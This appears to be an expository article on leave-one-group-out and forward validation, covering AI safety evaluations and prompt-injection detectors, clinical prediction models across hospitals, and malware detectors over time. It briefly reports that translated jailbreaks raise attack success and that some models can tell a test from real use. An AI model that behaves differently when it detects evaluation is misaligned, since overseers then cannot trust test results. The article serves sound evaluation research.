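# Leave-one-group-out validation as a test of whether AI safety evaluations hold in new deployments

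## The question, the method and the four assumptions behind it

Leave-one-group-out validation is a statistical method for estimating how well a finding will hold in a setting that nobody has measured yet. An analyst sorts the data by source, sets one source aside, builds a prediction from the others and scores it on the one left out, then repeats this for every source. Medical statisticians use the method to test whether a risk score developed at some hospitals works at another. AI researchers have recently begun using it for safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether an AI system produces harmful output, obeys an attacker or misbehaves in some other way. The industry calls these tests "evals", and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the word most often refers to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring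 rule.

After the test, the system is used on its deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs, users, tools and settings in real use. A low failure rate on the test prompts may not hold for a customer with unusual documents, a language that the test left out, or next month's traffic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release results and real-world performance.

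Language gives a simple example. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, in six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, for a total of 35 out of 375. The figures for single languages are rough because software translated the prompts and a small classifier labelled the replies, with no native speaker checking the labels. Gaikwad's significance test (p = 0.0013) also treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in five languages.

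Some other models show no such gap. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top safety score of 1.00 both in English and across four languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53 and DeepSeek V3.2 rose slightly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translating attacks raised their success rate against the open model Olmo from 0% to 13.7%, but that a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. The size and direction of the gap therefore vary by model and cannot be inferred from an English score alone.

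Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which none of 520 prompts drew a harmful reply. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{520}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.57%. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one prompt in 174 would draw a harmful reply, but only for prompts from the same distribution as the test. If $Q$ is the test distribution, $P$ the deployment distribution and $h$ the occurrence of harm, the result bounds $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$, the average under $Q$, but puts no limit on $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$ without an assumption that links the two distributions.

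Suppose a model fails on every request in Bengali and on nothing else. If one test prompt in 10,000 is in Bengali, the model passes a 520-prompt test about 95 times in 100, even if half its users write in Bengali. If none of the test prompts are in Bengali, adding more prompts like them will not expose the fault. Kaur also compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

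A distribution shift is a difference between the data behind an estimate and the data that a system meets later. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, distinguishes a change in the proportions of familiar groups from the arrival of new groups. A group (a "domain" in the paper) is a set of data from one source, such as a hospital, customer, language, dataset, model release or month. If only the proportions change, an analyst who has a failure rate $r_g$ for each group and knows the new shares $q_g$ can compute the expected failure rate, $\sum_g q_g r_g$. With Gaikwad's failure rates of 0% in English and 10.7% in Swahili, a move from 5% to 40% Swahili traffic raises the expected rate from 0.5% to 4.3%. Leave-one-group-out validation addresses the case of a new group, for which $r_g$ is unknown.

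### A random split and a group split

Most of the safety work with this method concerns detectors, which are classifiers that flag attacks or misuse in a model's inputs or outputs. A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. Both rates depend on the threshold, the suspicion score at which the detector flags an input. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

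Analysts usually estimate such figures by cross-validation. They split the data at random into $k$ parts, commonly five or ten, train on all but one, and test on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has served as the test set, then average the results. A small invented example shows the weakness of splitting at random.

A company wants to detect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. It has four collections of 1,000 prompts each. Two contain only attacks: hacking contest entries, which all start with a row of asterisks, and forum posts, which are all in capitals. The other two contain only harmless office emails and help-desk questions. Suppose the detector learns a crude rule in training: flag any prompt whose format appeared only in attacks, and pass everything else.

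| Test data | What it contains | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all four collections | Attacks and harmless text | 100% |
| Contest entries, after training on the other three | Attacks | 0% |
| Forum posts, after training on the other three | Attacks | 0% |
| Office emails, after training on the other three | Harmless text | 100% |
| Help-desk questions, after training on the other three | Harmless text | 100% |

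Under the random split, asterisks and capitals both appear in the training data, and the detector looks perfect. When whole collections are left out, it misses all 2,000 attacks, a false negative rate of 100%. The false positive rate is zero, and the AUC over all four rounds is 0.5 because attacks and harmless prompts now get the same score. A detector with the opposite rule, passing only familiar harmless formats, would have caught every attack but blocked every harmless prompt.

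The same shortcut is available in real collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 17 datasets for testing detectors. Six contained only attacks, and five contained only harmless text. A detector trained on such material can do very well by treating the format of one jailbreak collection as malicious and the format of the Enron company emails as safe. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tested one detector design on a random split and on a test set where most attacks belonged to three types absent from training. The design scored 100% on the random split, where 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. It scored 75.5% on the other test set, where flagging every prompt would have scored 66%.

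In general terms, take groups $D_1, \dots, D_K$ and let $f_{-k}$ be the detector or forecast that the analyst builds from every group except $D_k$. The result for group $k$ is

$$S_k = M(f_{-k}, D_k),$$

where $M$ is accuracy, AUC, forecast error or some other measure. The output is $K$ separate results, and the spread among them matters as much as their mean. When each group is a benchmark dataset, the procedure goes by the name leave-one-dataset-out. Clinical statisticians call it internal-external cross-validation when the groups are hospitals, studies or regions.

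Evidence about new groups grows with the number of groups tested, and a large number of prompts can hide how few groups there are. Kaur gives a standard correction for prompts that come in clusters, such as variations on one template. With $m$ prompts per cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ within clusters, $n$ prompts carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. *READY or Not* (2026), on testing AI agents for businesses, states that the sampling unit must match the unit over which the claim is meant to generalise. For example, a claim about new customers needs a sample of customers.

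### The argument and its four assumptions

The step from held-out results to a statement about safety is an argument with four premises.

1. The results measure the same thing in every group.
2. Nothing that the analyst fitted or tuned has seen the held-out group.
3. The next deployment is exchangeable with the groups already observed. Roughly, it could have swapped places with any of them without changing the probabilities.
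4. The summary that the analyst reports, such as an average over groups, is the quantity that matters for safety.

If all four hold, the held-out results are a fair forecast for the next deployment. Each can fail without the others.

Measuring safety the same way in every group is difficult. Gaikwad began with 100 prompts and dropped 25 about copyright. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so on those prompts its incompetence would have counted as safety. If groups have different graders, part of the gap between them may also come from the grading. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring procedure changed safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did.

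A held-out group can influence a detector even when it is left out of training. Choosing the detector's threshold, settings or version by looking at held-out results fits the detector to those results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a study of image classifiers, criticized some earlier papers for not reporting how they chose their settings, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. *READY or Not* requires a fresh held-out evaluation after any change made once the results have been seen. Training data closely related to the held-out group can also give the detector information about that group. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) therefore runs the test twice, once leaving out a single dataset and once leaving out its whole family. Average performance falls to around chance when the whole family is left out. A public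 benchmark may also be in the pretraining text of the language model underneath a detector, and leaving it out of the final training step does not remove it from that text.

Careful work can mostly solve those two problems. Exchangeability is different because it is a claim about a group that nobody has observed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this assumption openly for the version of the method they use to choose settings. They assume that training and test domains all come from one "meta-distribution" over domains. Schultzberg (2026), writing at Spotify, also needs exchangeability in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which asks when a company may release a change to an AI product based on offline tests, without a live experiment. The answer uses past changes to predict the next one, so all of them must come from the same population of changes. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption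 in the paper.

There are specific reasons to doubt it for AI systems. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that the inputs to a conversational system may depend on the model's own replies, the interface and what users choose to do. A new model can therefore change the traffic it receives. Attackers also study a detector and adjust to it. Some models can tell a test from real use, so even a test that faithfully copies past groups may not draw out the behaviour that matters.

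How to summarise the held-out scores depends on a judgement about harm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that averaging over held-out domains suits someone who wants good expected performance. Koh and colleagues also use the average for new domains, but when the proportions of known groups change, they usually use the worst group's score. Their example is a classifier of land use in satellite images, which is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. In the invented example above, a detector that stops no attacks still averages 50% across its four held-out scores. A safety team that fears one disastrous deployment needs to know the spread of the scores and how low they go, but with five or six groups, the low end is what the data show least well.

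### Related methods and present use

Random cross-validation measures performance only on new prompts from the old sources. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two halves of a random split "independent" when both come from the same dataset. A single external test set adds a new source, but one result cannot show how much results vary between sources. Collins and colleagues think a run of good external results makes success elsewhere more likely, "although clearly there is no guarantee".

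In red-teaming, people or automated attackers deliberately search for failures by changing their inputs until one works. This can prove that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur at the next customer, because red-teamers do not sample customers. Leaving out a group, in turn, does not test a detector against deliberate attacks, because nobody designed the held-out data to beat it. Fomin therefore treats adaptive attacks and distribution shift as separate problems and recommends testing for both before release.

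Monitoring after release observes the real deployment, which no held-out group can replace, but only once users are already exposed. It also misses a problem that Schultzberg describes. If a company releases changes based on test results alone, it stops collecting live experimental results for those changes, so the tests can lose their predictive value without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the changes to a live experiment anyway.

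Leave-one-group-out validation has only recently been used in AI safety, mostly to test detectors. Fomin wrote in 2026 that researchers had not adopted the leave-one-dataset-out protocol for classifiers of malicious prompts, although it was well established elsewhere in machine learning. Later, in *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) included it among ten checks on a commercial detector, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cited several papers arguing that standard splits overstate detector quality.

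Fewer studies apply the method to the behaviour of the AI models themselves. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from a fine-tuning dataset whether it will make a model misbehave. It holds out datasets and models together, so the forecaster learns from 12 weaker models and is tested on the five most capable. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use an unreleased model to replay past conversations and forecast how often it will misbehave, then compare the forecast with real traffic after release. Their design does not hold out each group in turn, but it also depends on the future resembling the past, because users must bring the new model conversations much like those they brought to the old one.

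## Leaving out one hospital at a time in clinical prediction

Medicine has long used this method, and the problem it tests for is older. According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023), in 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to diseases, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall then tried data from three sites and met the same failure, which they attributed to differences between sites in the probabilities that link symptoms to diseases. About twenty years after Warner, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic system at one site that would work at others, because surveys had shown how much diseases vary from place to place.

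A clinical prediction model is an equation that uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability of a disease or a later event. The data often come from many hospitals, general practices or earlier studies, which statisticians call clusters. Internal-external cross-validation uses only the developers' own data (internal) but tests the model each time on a cluster that was not used to fit it (external). *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) cites a 2004 paper by Royston, Parmar and Sylvester for this method, and Steyerberg and Harrell (2016), among others, for the advice to validate a model in new centres before using it.

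*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 cardiovascular prediction studies that drew on more than one centre. In 39, the statistical analysis ignored which centre a patient came from, and 23 didn't describe what kind of centres had taken part. TRIPOD, the main reporting checklist for prediction models, gave no detailed advice on data grouped by centre when it appeared in 2015, but a separate 19-item checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, now does. Its items, explained in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023), include reporting how much performance differs between clusters, such as hospitals. The paper rates internal-external cross-validation as more informative than a single split by hospital, and a single split by hospital as preferable to a random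 split.

### The procedure

Suppose that $K$ hospitals have supplied patient records.

1. Set aside every patient from one hospital.
2. Build the model on the other $K-1$ hospitals, repeating every step that will produce the final model, including the choice of predictors and the tuning of settings.
3. Predict the risk of each patient in the held-out hospital, compare the predictions with what happened, and record each performance measure with its standard error.
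4. Return that hospital to the pool, remove the next one, and continue until each has served once as the test.
5. Combine the $K$ results by random-effects meta-analysis and inspect their spread.
6. If both the average and the spread are acceptable, fit the final model on all $K$ hospitals.

The third step involves an implicit choice, which *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) spells out. Some models have a separate baseline risk for each hospital, and a new hospital has no such value yet. The analyst can estimate one from the new hospital's patients, calculate it from the known frequency of the outcome there, or use the average over the old hospitals. Only the last option tests how the model performs without local information.

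Random-effects meta-analysis, in the fifth step, assumes that true performance differs between hospitals. Let $\hat\theta_k$ be the result in hospital $k$, $s_k$ its standard error, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of true performance across hospitals, which is the between-group variation. The pooled result is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_k w_k \hat\theta_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{s_k^2 + \tau^2}.$$

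Suppose a large hospital has a standard error of 0.01 and a small one has 0.05. If $\tau$ is zero, the large hospital gets 25 times the weight of the small one. If $\tau$ is 0.1, it gets only about 1.2 times the weight, because measuring one hospital more precisely does not reduce the variation between hospitals.

De Jong and colleagues warn that no current method estimates $\tau$ reliably with fewer than ten clusters (here, hospitals), or when some clusters are small or the outcome is rare. The median study in the sample of Wynants and colleagues had ten centres, so many multicentre studies have too few for a reliable estimate.

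The $K$ scores also come from $K$ temporary models, none of which doctors will use. With 225 practices this hardly matters, since each temporary model is trained on almost all the data. With four hospitals of equal size, each temporary model misses a quarter of the data and some of the variety between hospitals, so its score may differ noticeably from the final model's.

### Why the ranking can hold while the risks are wrong

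Clinical researchers measure two properties in each held-out hospital. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the AUC. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and it has several measures:

- The observed/expected ratio divides the number of events that occurred by the number predicted. Its ideal value is 1.
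- Calibration-in-the-large also compares the overall level of risk with the predictions, but on the log-odds scale, where the ideal value is 0.
- The calibration slope concerns the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

An invented example shows how a model can keep one of the two properties and lose the other. The model estimates the risk that an infection will resist an antibiotic. It was developed at hospitals where 20% of infections are resistant, and it is then used at one where 40% are. Suppose nothing else differs, so every patient's odds of resistance are higher by the same factor, $(0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) \approx 2.7$.

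| Patient | Predicted risk | True risk at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 12% |
| B | 20% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 73% |

The c-statistic stays the same because it depends only on the order of the patients' predicted risks, which hasn't changed. But a doctor who switches patients to a stronger drug when their predicted risk is above 30% would leave patient B on the weaker one, although B's true risk is 40%.

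Real data show the same pattern. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024), de Winkel, Maas and colleagues refitted a model that predicts recovery after a ruptured brain aneurysm, leaving out each of 14 studies in turn. The c-statistic was 0.75 in a trial at Heinrich Heine University and 0.73 in a Chicago registry, both close to the average of 0.74. But the calibration intercepts were –1.40 and 0.75, so the odds of a poor recovery were roughly a quarter of those predicted in the first study and twice those predicted in the second. The studies had only 60 and 75 patients, but both confidence intervals exclude perfect calibration.

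The distinction also matters for AI safety tools. A detector may rank attacks above harmless text equally well at two customers, while the same threshold blocks far too much harmless text at one of them. For a forecast of how often a model will misbehave, only calibration matters.

### Heart failure in 225 general practices

The largest of these studies covers 871,687 people aged 55 or over in England, of whom 43,987 developed heart failure during a median follow-up of 5.8 years. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, used their records to compare eight models. The simplest had four predictors and four coefficients. The most complex had eight predictors with curved effects and interactions, for a total of 66 coefficients. The team left out each of 225 general practices in turn. These are the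 results for a model with eight predictors and no curves or interactions:

| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.808 | 0.804 to 0.812 | 0.756 to 0.852 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.950 | 0.922 to 0.977 | 0.640 to 1.408 |
| Calibration slope | 1.023 | 1.007 to 1.039 | 0.833 to 1.214 |

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the result in one new group, so it allows for the differences between practices, while a confidence interval describes only the average. For every 100 cases of heart failure that the model predicts, the average practice will see about 95, with a confidence interval of three cases either way. A single new practice might see anywhere from 64 to 141, which is the prediction interval. The c-statistic in a new practice would very probably be above 0.75, so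 the model should rank patients by risk usefully almost anywhere in this population.

Extra complexity helped little. The four-predictor model reached a c-statistic of 0.792, and no model exceeded 0.809. One of the 66-coefficient models looked almost perfectly calibrated when the team plotted predicted against observed risk for the whole population, but its prediction interval for the observed/expected ratio ran from 0.572 to 1.530, wider than that of the plainer model in the table. In the whole-population plot, practices where it predicted too many cases had offset practices where it predicted too few. A random split of patients would have tested the model on the same mixture of practices, so it would not have revealed this variation.

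Cholesterol was missing for 72% of people and smoking status for 66%, and Takada and colleagues note that their method of filling in missing values may have favoured the simpler models. They therefore repeated the comparison on 16,280 stroke patients from 14 countries, where only 6% of the data were missing. Complex models again gained little. Adding predictors improved discrimination, but discrimination then varied more from one group to the next. Leaving out one group at a time showed both effects, while bootstrapping, which tests a model on random redraws of the same patients, showed only the improvement.

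### A forecast for London

A fair test of leave-one-group-out validation compares the performance it predicts with the model's actual performance in a region whose data played no part in the validation. Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) did this for COVID-19 in *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised*, using data from 74,944 patients at 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. Their model uses 11 facts known at admission, such as age, oxygen saturation and respiratory rate, to estimate the risk that a patient will die or need critical care or help with breathing.

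They rotated through eight health-service regions with 66,705 patients, then fitted the model on all eight and applied it to 8,239 patients in London.

| Measure | Range over eight held-out regions | Pooled result | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Calibration slope | 0.95 to 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | –0.19 to 0.15 | –0.01 | 0.00 |

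The new model's performance in London fell within the range of its performance in the other regions on every measure. DL-Poor, an earlier model for the same outcome, did poorly in the London patients, with a c-statistic of 0.67 and a calibration slope of only 0.13, so the new model's result there was not one that any reasonable model would have achieved. However, the new model overestimated risk in Scotland and South West England and underestimated it in Wales.

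The rotation was flawed because the team chose the 11 predictors using data from all eight regions, keeping those that proved useful in more than half of them. In each round, it re-estimated only the predictors' weights, so the held-out region had already influenced which predictors the model used. The effect was probably small, given so many patients and so few predictors. The London result supports this, because London's data were not used to choose the predictors.

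London was a new location for the model, but its patients fell ill in the same months of 2020 as the others, under the same national health service, and staff recorded their data on the same form. The model also did well the following winter, with a c-statistic of 0.76 among patients admitted up to February 2021, according to *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*. Even so, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* calls for a new validation now that vaccines and other treatments have arrived.

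*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* uses the same study as a worked example and assumes that London is exchangeable with the other regions. The result is consistent with that assumption, but one region is weak evidence for it.

### Why models fail in new hospitals

Lasko and colleagues distinguish analysts' mistakes, such as letting information about the outcome leak into the training data, from differences inherent in clinical practice. Careful work can remove the mistakes but not the differences, which come from the patients, the measurements, the care and how often the outcome occurs.

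A more uniform mix of patients can lower the c-statistic even when every predicted risk is right, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. One trial in the aneurysm study had excluded 90% of the patients it screened, leaving mostly people with a good outlook. The c-statistic in that trial was only 0.68, which de Winkel and colleagues attribute partly to this selection.

Differences in measurement between hospitals are easy to overlook. Two hospitals may define a disease differently, report a blood test in different units or file the same test under different codes. Lasko and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. The model performed worse in an outside evaluation, partly because the evaluators had defined sepsis more carefully.

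Clinical data reflect how hospitals deliver care. Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so the presence of a result can help predict a patient's outcome, as can a weekend timestamp or the machine that took an X-ray. A powerful model can learn these local patterns, which may not predict anything at another hospital. Treatment can even reverse the apparent effect of a risk factor. In the data behind a well-known 1997 model of pneumonia deaths, patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them directly to intensive care. The pattern was real under that policy, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide which patients to send home.

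Outcome frequency is the easiest difference to correct for, and *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a correction can achieve. The study used 7.5 million laboratory results from four US academic medical centres to predict whether an antibiotic will work before the laboratory result is available. On a national scale of neighbourhood deprivation from 1 to 100, the median patient was at 3 at Stanford and at 80 in East Carolina. Across the centres, the share of results that staff had inferred from other tests rather than measured directly ranged from 7% to 21%. The team trained models on Stanford patients alone and tested them at the other centres. The largest drop in AUC that the paper shows was from 0.838 to 0.738, for vancomycin in East Carolina.

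The study's main results are a median AUC of 0.77 for urine samples and 0.70 for blood samples from hospital inpatients. These come from a random split of patients with all four centres in the training data, so they don't estimate performance at a fifth centre. The team did leave out each centre in turn to test a correction for local resistance rates. If $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the resistance rate in the training data and $\pi_{\text{local}}$ the rate at the new hospital, the corrected risk is

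$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{local}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{model}}) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}}) + \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{local}}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is the adjustment that would have repaired the predictions for patients A, B and C. It leaves the ranking alone.

The correction cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points across 20 combinations of model and held-out centre, and it helped in 15 of them. In the five combinations where the local rate differed from the training rate by at least three points, the gap shrank from 6.1 to 3.7. Much of the error remained. The formula assumes that only the frequency of resistance has changed, but other things also change at real hospitals. The test also favoured the formula, because Nateghi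 Haredasht and colleagues used the held-out centre's true resistance rate, which a new hospital would have to estimate from past records.

Collecting more patients does not remove these differences. Zhang and colleagues show this for models that predict a quantity, such as length of stay. In the simplest case, where centres differ only in their baseline level, the average squared error in a new centre is

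$$\text{error} = \text{estimation error} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}.$$

More data shrinks only the first term. The second term, the variance between centres, and the third, the variance among patients within a centre, do not depend on the size of the training set. In one of their simulations these variances were 4 and 1, so no model without local information could have an error below 5. Including more centres reduced error more than adding patients from the same ones. With 200 patients spread over five centres, the better of two fitting methods had an error of 5.90. With the same number of patients spread over 40 centres, the error fell to 5.21, close to the minimum.

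### Objections and replies

The aneurysm study is a strong argument against relying on one test on a wholly separate dataset, which some researchers trust more than any rotation through the developers' own data. When de Winkel and colleagues treated each of their 14 held-out studies as if it were the only external test, the c-statistic ranged from 0.52, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84, whereas tests on random redraws of the full dataset had given an estimate of 0.77. They attribute 92% of the variation in the c-statistic to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. A reader who saw only one of the 14 tests could have concluded that the model was useless or excellent, depending on the dataset.

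The complaint that the method covers only the kinds of hospital in the data is harder to answer, and Wynants and colleagues accept it. Good results across several specialist centres in one country suggest that a model will work at other specialist centres there, but don't guarantee that it will work at general hospitals or in other countries. The centres that join studies may also be unusual, for example because they have a research interest in the disease. All four centres in the antibiotic study were academic, and according to the paper, performance in community hospitals is unknown. An analyst can measure how much a new hospital's patients differ from the old ones, but only outcomes from hospitals of the missing kind can show whether the model works there. Similarly, an AI company that tests a detector on logs from customers who agreed to share them doesn't know how well it works for customers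 who refused.

Developers usually run the procedure on their own models, which de Winkel and colleagues list among its disadvantages. They suggest that developers publish the model's formula, the code and the data so that others can repeat the work. Gupta and colleagues went further by keeping London out of development altogether. Collins and colleagues generally advise against this because it withholds data that could improve the model. They prefer to develop on all the data, use the procedure to study differences between clusters, and leave external validation to later studies with new data. The better choice depends on how much data there is. Gupta and colleagues still had 66,705 patients after setting London aside, so they lost little by keeping an untouched test set, but a team with 600 patients would lose far more.

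Developers can also change the model after seeing the held-out results. De Jong and colleagues propose adding predictors one at a time according to how each affects both the average performance in held-out clusters and its spread. This can produce a steadier model, but the held-out scores are then no longer an independent estimate of how it will perform. Collins and colleagues mention the option of dropping a cluster where the model performs badly and developing a new model without it. The remaining scores will then look better, but they no longer support claims about hospitals like the one dropped.

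Takada and colleagues concede that local updating may be unavoidable however much data the developers have. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Reps that supports this. Reps combined models from several healthcare databases and tested the combinations on a database left out of training. Discrimination there improved, but calibration was still poor. Even if each hospital has to recalibrate the model, leaving out one hospital at a time shows, before anyone uses the model, how large the local correction may need to be. A practice that has counted its own heart failure cases for a few years can then make that correction, while a practice without such a count has only the range of 64 to 141 cases for every 100 predicted.

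## Leaving out a time period, and testing only on the future

The London test of the COVID-19 model used data from a new region but from the same months of 2020. Most deployments also move forward in time, as when a detector trained on this year's prompts screens next year's. An analyst can treat months as groups, just like hospitals, but months come in order, and a test that ignores the order can let a detector learn from data that nobody would have had at the time.

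### Two ways to split six months

Suppose a company has labelled prompts from January to June. In leave-one-period-out validation, it leaves out each month in turn, trains on all the others, earlier and later, and tests on the month it left out. In forward validation, it trains only on the months before the test month.

| Test month | Training months, leave-one-period-out | Training months, forward validation |
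|---|---|---|
| January | February to June | None, so no test |
| February | January, March to June | January |
| March | January, February, April to June | January, February |
| April | January to March, May, June | January to March |
| May | January to April, June | January to April |
| June | January to May | January to May |

For periods $D_1, \dots, D_T$, the two results for period $t$ are

$$S_t^{\text{out}} = M(f_{-t}, D_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_t^{\text{forward}} = M(f_{<t}, D_t),$$

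where $f_{-t}$ comes from every period except $t$ and $f_{<t}$ only from the periods before it. The two methods agree only for the last month. Holding out March while training on April tests whether a detector can fill a gap between known months. Deployment requires it to extrapolate beyond the last one.

Predicting a future month is harder than filling in a missing one. If jailbreaks rise steadily from 1% of traffic in January to 6% in June, the average of February and April gives March's 3% exactly, while carrying February's figure forward gives 2%. If the rate instead moves up or down at random, with independent monthly changes of variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the two neighbouring months has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/2$, while carrying the latest figure forward by $h$ months has one of $h\sigma^2$. By the sixth month, that is 12 times the error from filling the gap.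 Real models also tend to get worse the further they are from the period they are tested on. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, every model of cardiovascular risk lost accuracy as the patients' starting dates moved further from the reference years of 1999 and 2000.

A forward test should follow the same update schedule as the real system. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) compared three schedules on hospital data: train only once, on the first two years; retrain every year on the previous year alone; or retrain every year on the full history. A company that will update its detector once a year learns little from a test that retrains it weekly.

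Forward validation has drawbacks too. It gives one fewer result, and the early rounds use little training data, so a poor score for February may be due to a small training set rather than a change in the prompts.

### How the future gets into the training data

Security researchers measured this problem in malware detection before language-model jailbreaks existed. Papers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android malware detectors. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall, the share of malware that the detector flags. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In ten-fold random cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored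 0.58 and 0.32.

Malware comes in families of near-copies. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data, and the detector then recognises its relatives in the test data. In real use, a detector trained in 2014 has never seen a family that first appears in 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
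2. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches its share in real use, which the team put at about 10% for Android.

The third condition matters because precision depends on how common malware is, so a test in the correct time order can still give a misleading score. A hypothetical detector might catch 80% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of 1,000 apps are malware, it flags 80 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.71. If 90% are malware, it flags 720 malicious apps and five harmless ones, and its F1 score rises to 0.89, although the detector hasn't changed. In the real experiment, MaMaDroid scored 0.32 on future apps when malware made up 10% of the training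 and test data, and 0.96 when it made up 90% of both.

The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on 259,230 apps from a five-year period. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and the score of DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same kind of input, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. In the original study, which tested over two years, DeepDrebin had scored higher than Drebin, at 0.64 against 0.58. The later study tested over four years and used fewer input features, so the comparison isn't exact, but a detector's good results over two years may not last for four.

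**Labels that arrive late.** Antivirus programs sometimes change their verdict on an app, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work showing that verdicts settle after about a year. They ended their dataset in 2016 so that the labels would be reliable. This makes the scores more accurate, but it also means that the detector trained on verdicts for 2014 that nobody could have been sure of on 1 January 2015. A stricter test would admit a training example only if its label had arrived by the day of deployment:

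$$\text{date of example} + \text{delay of its label} \le \text{date of deployment}.$$

If labels take a year to arrive, a detector launched in January 2015 could learn only from apps that appeared up to January 2014, which leaves a one-year gap between training and test data. A misuse detector would have a similar gap if its labels came from investigations that take months.

**Outcomes already under way.** A second kind of gap separates the input from the event to be predicted. Nestor and colleagues used data from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would die there. They included only stays of at least 36 hours, so that the model could not score well by recognising patients who were already dying or leaving when it made the prediction.

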